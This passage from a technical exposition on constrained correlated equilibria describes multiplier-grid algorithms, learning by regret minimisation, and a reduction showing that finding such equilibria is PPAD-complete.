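| **Fixed number of actions** | polynomial for each fixed ε |
| **Costs after a deviation don't depend on the others' play** | polynomial, even for ε = 0 |

The first two algorithms use a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint. Suppose a deviating player may violate the constraints but loses the multiplier for each unit of expected cost above 0 and gains it for each unit below. The most the player can then earn is an upper bound on what a safe deviation can earn, and the two are equal at the right multipliers. For fixed multipliers, the requirement that obeying earns at least this much is linear in p, so the algorithms try every combination of multipliers on a grid and solve a linear program for each. With two players, two constraints each, a margin of 0.1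 and ε = 0.1, the grid has 20,301 points per player, or about 412 million combinations.

In the third case, the safe deviations are the same for every p, so the set of equilibria is convex again. This happens for CCE, for example, when each player's costs depend only on their own action. Players can also learn such an equilibrium by minimising regret over their safe deviations, with an error of order 1/√T after T rounds.

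The 2023 paper left open whether an efficient algorithm can find even one constrained equilibrium in general. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni et al., 2025) proved that the problem is PPAD-complete, even with two players, constant deviations and an error that shrinks only polynomially with the size of the game.

The idea is to use a constraint to cancel the benefit of correlation. Take a zero-sum game in which Column gets B(x, y) and Row gets −B(x, y), and require Row to play each action as often overall as Column does. Let h be these common frequencies. Row's only safe constant deviation is to play h independently of the mediator. Since this brings no gain, Column's payoff in equilibrium is at most B(h, h). Column has no constraints and could commit to any strategy y, so the same payoff is at least B(h, y). Together these give

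B(h, h) ≥ B(h, y) for every y,

so h is a best response to itself. For suitable B, finding such an h is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game. Without the constraint, the game would be an ordinary zero-sum game, which a linear program solves.

Computing a constrained Φ-equilibrium is no harder than computing a Nash equilibrium of the constrained game, because any such Nash equilibrium is a constrained Φ-equilibrium for every Φ. For a fixed number of players and a fixed ε, the 2023 algorithms take quasi-polynomial time, about k^(log k) for k actions. The 2025 paper shows that this running time is essentially optimal if the hardest PPAD problems take exponential time.
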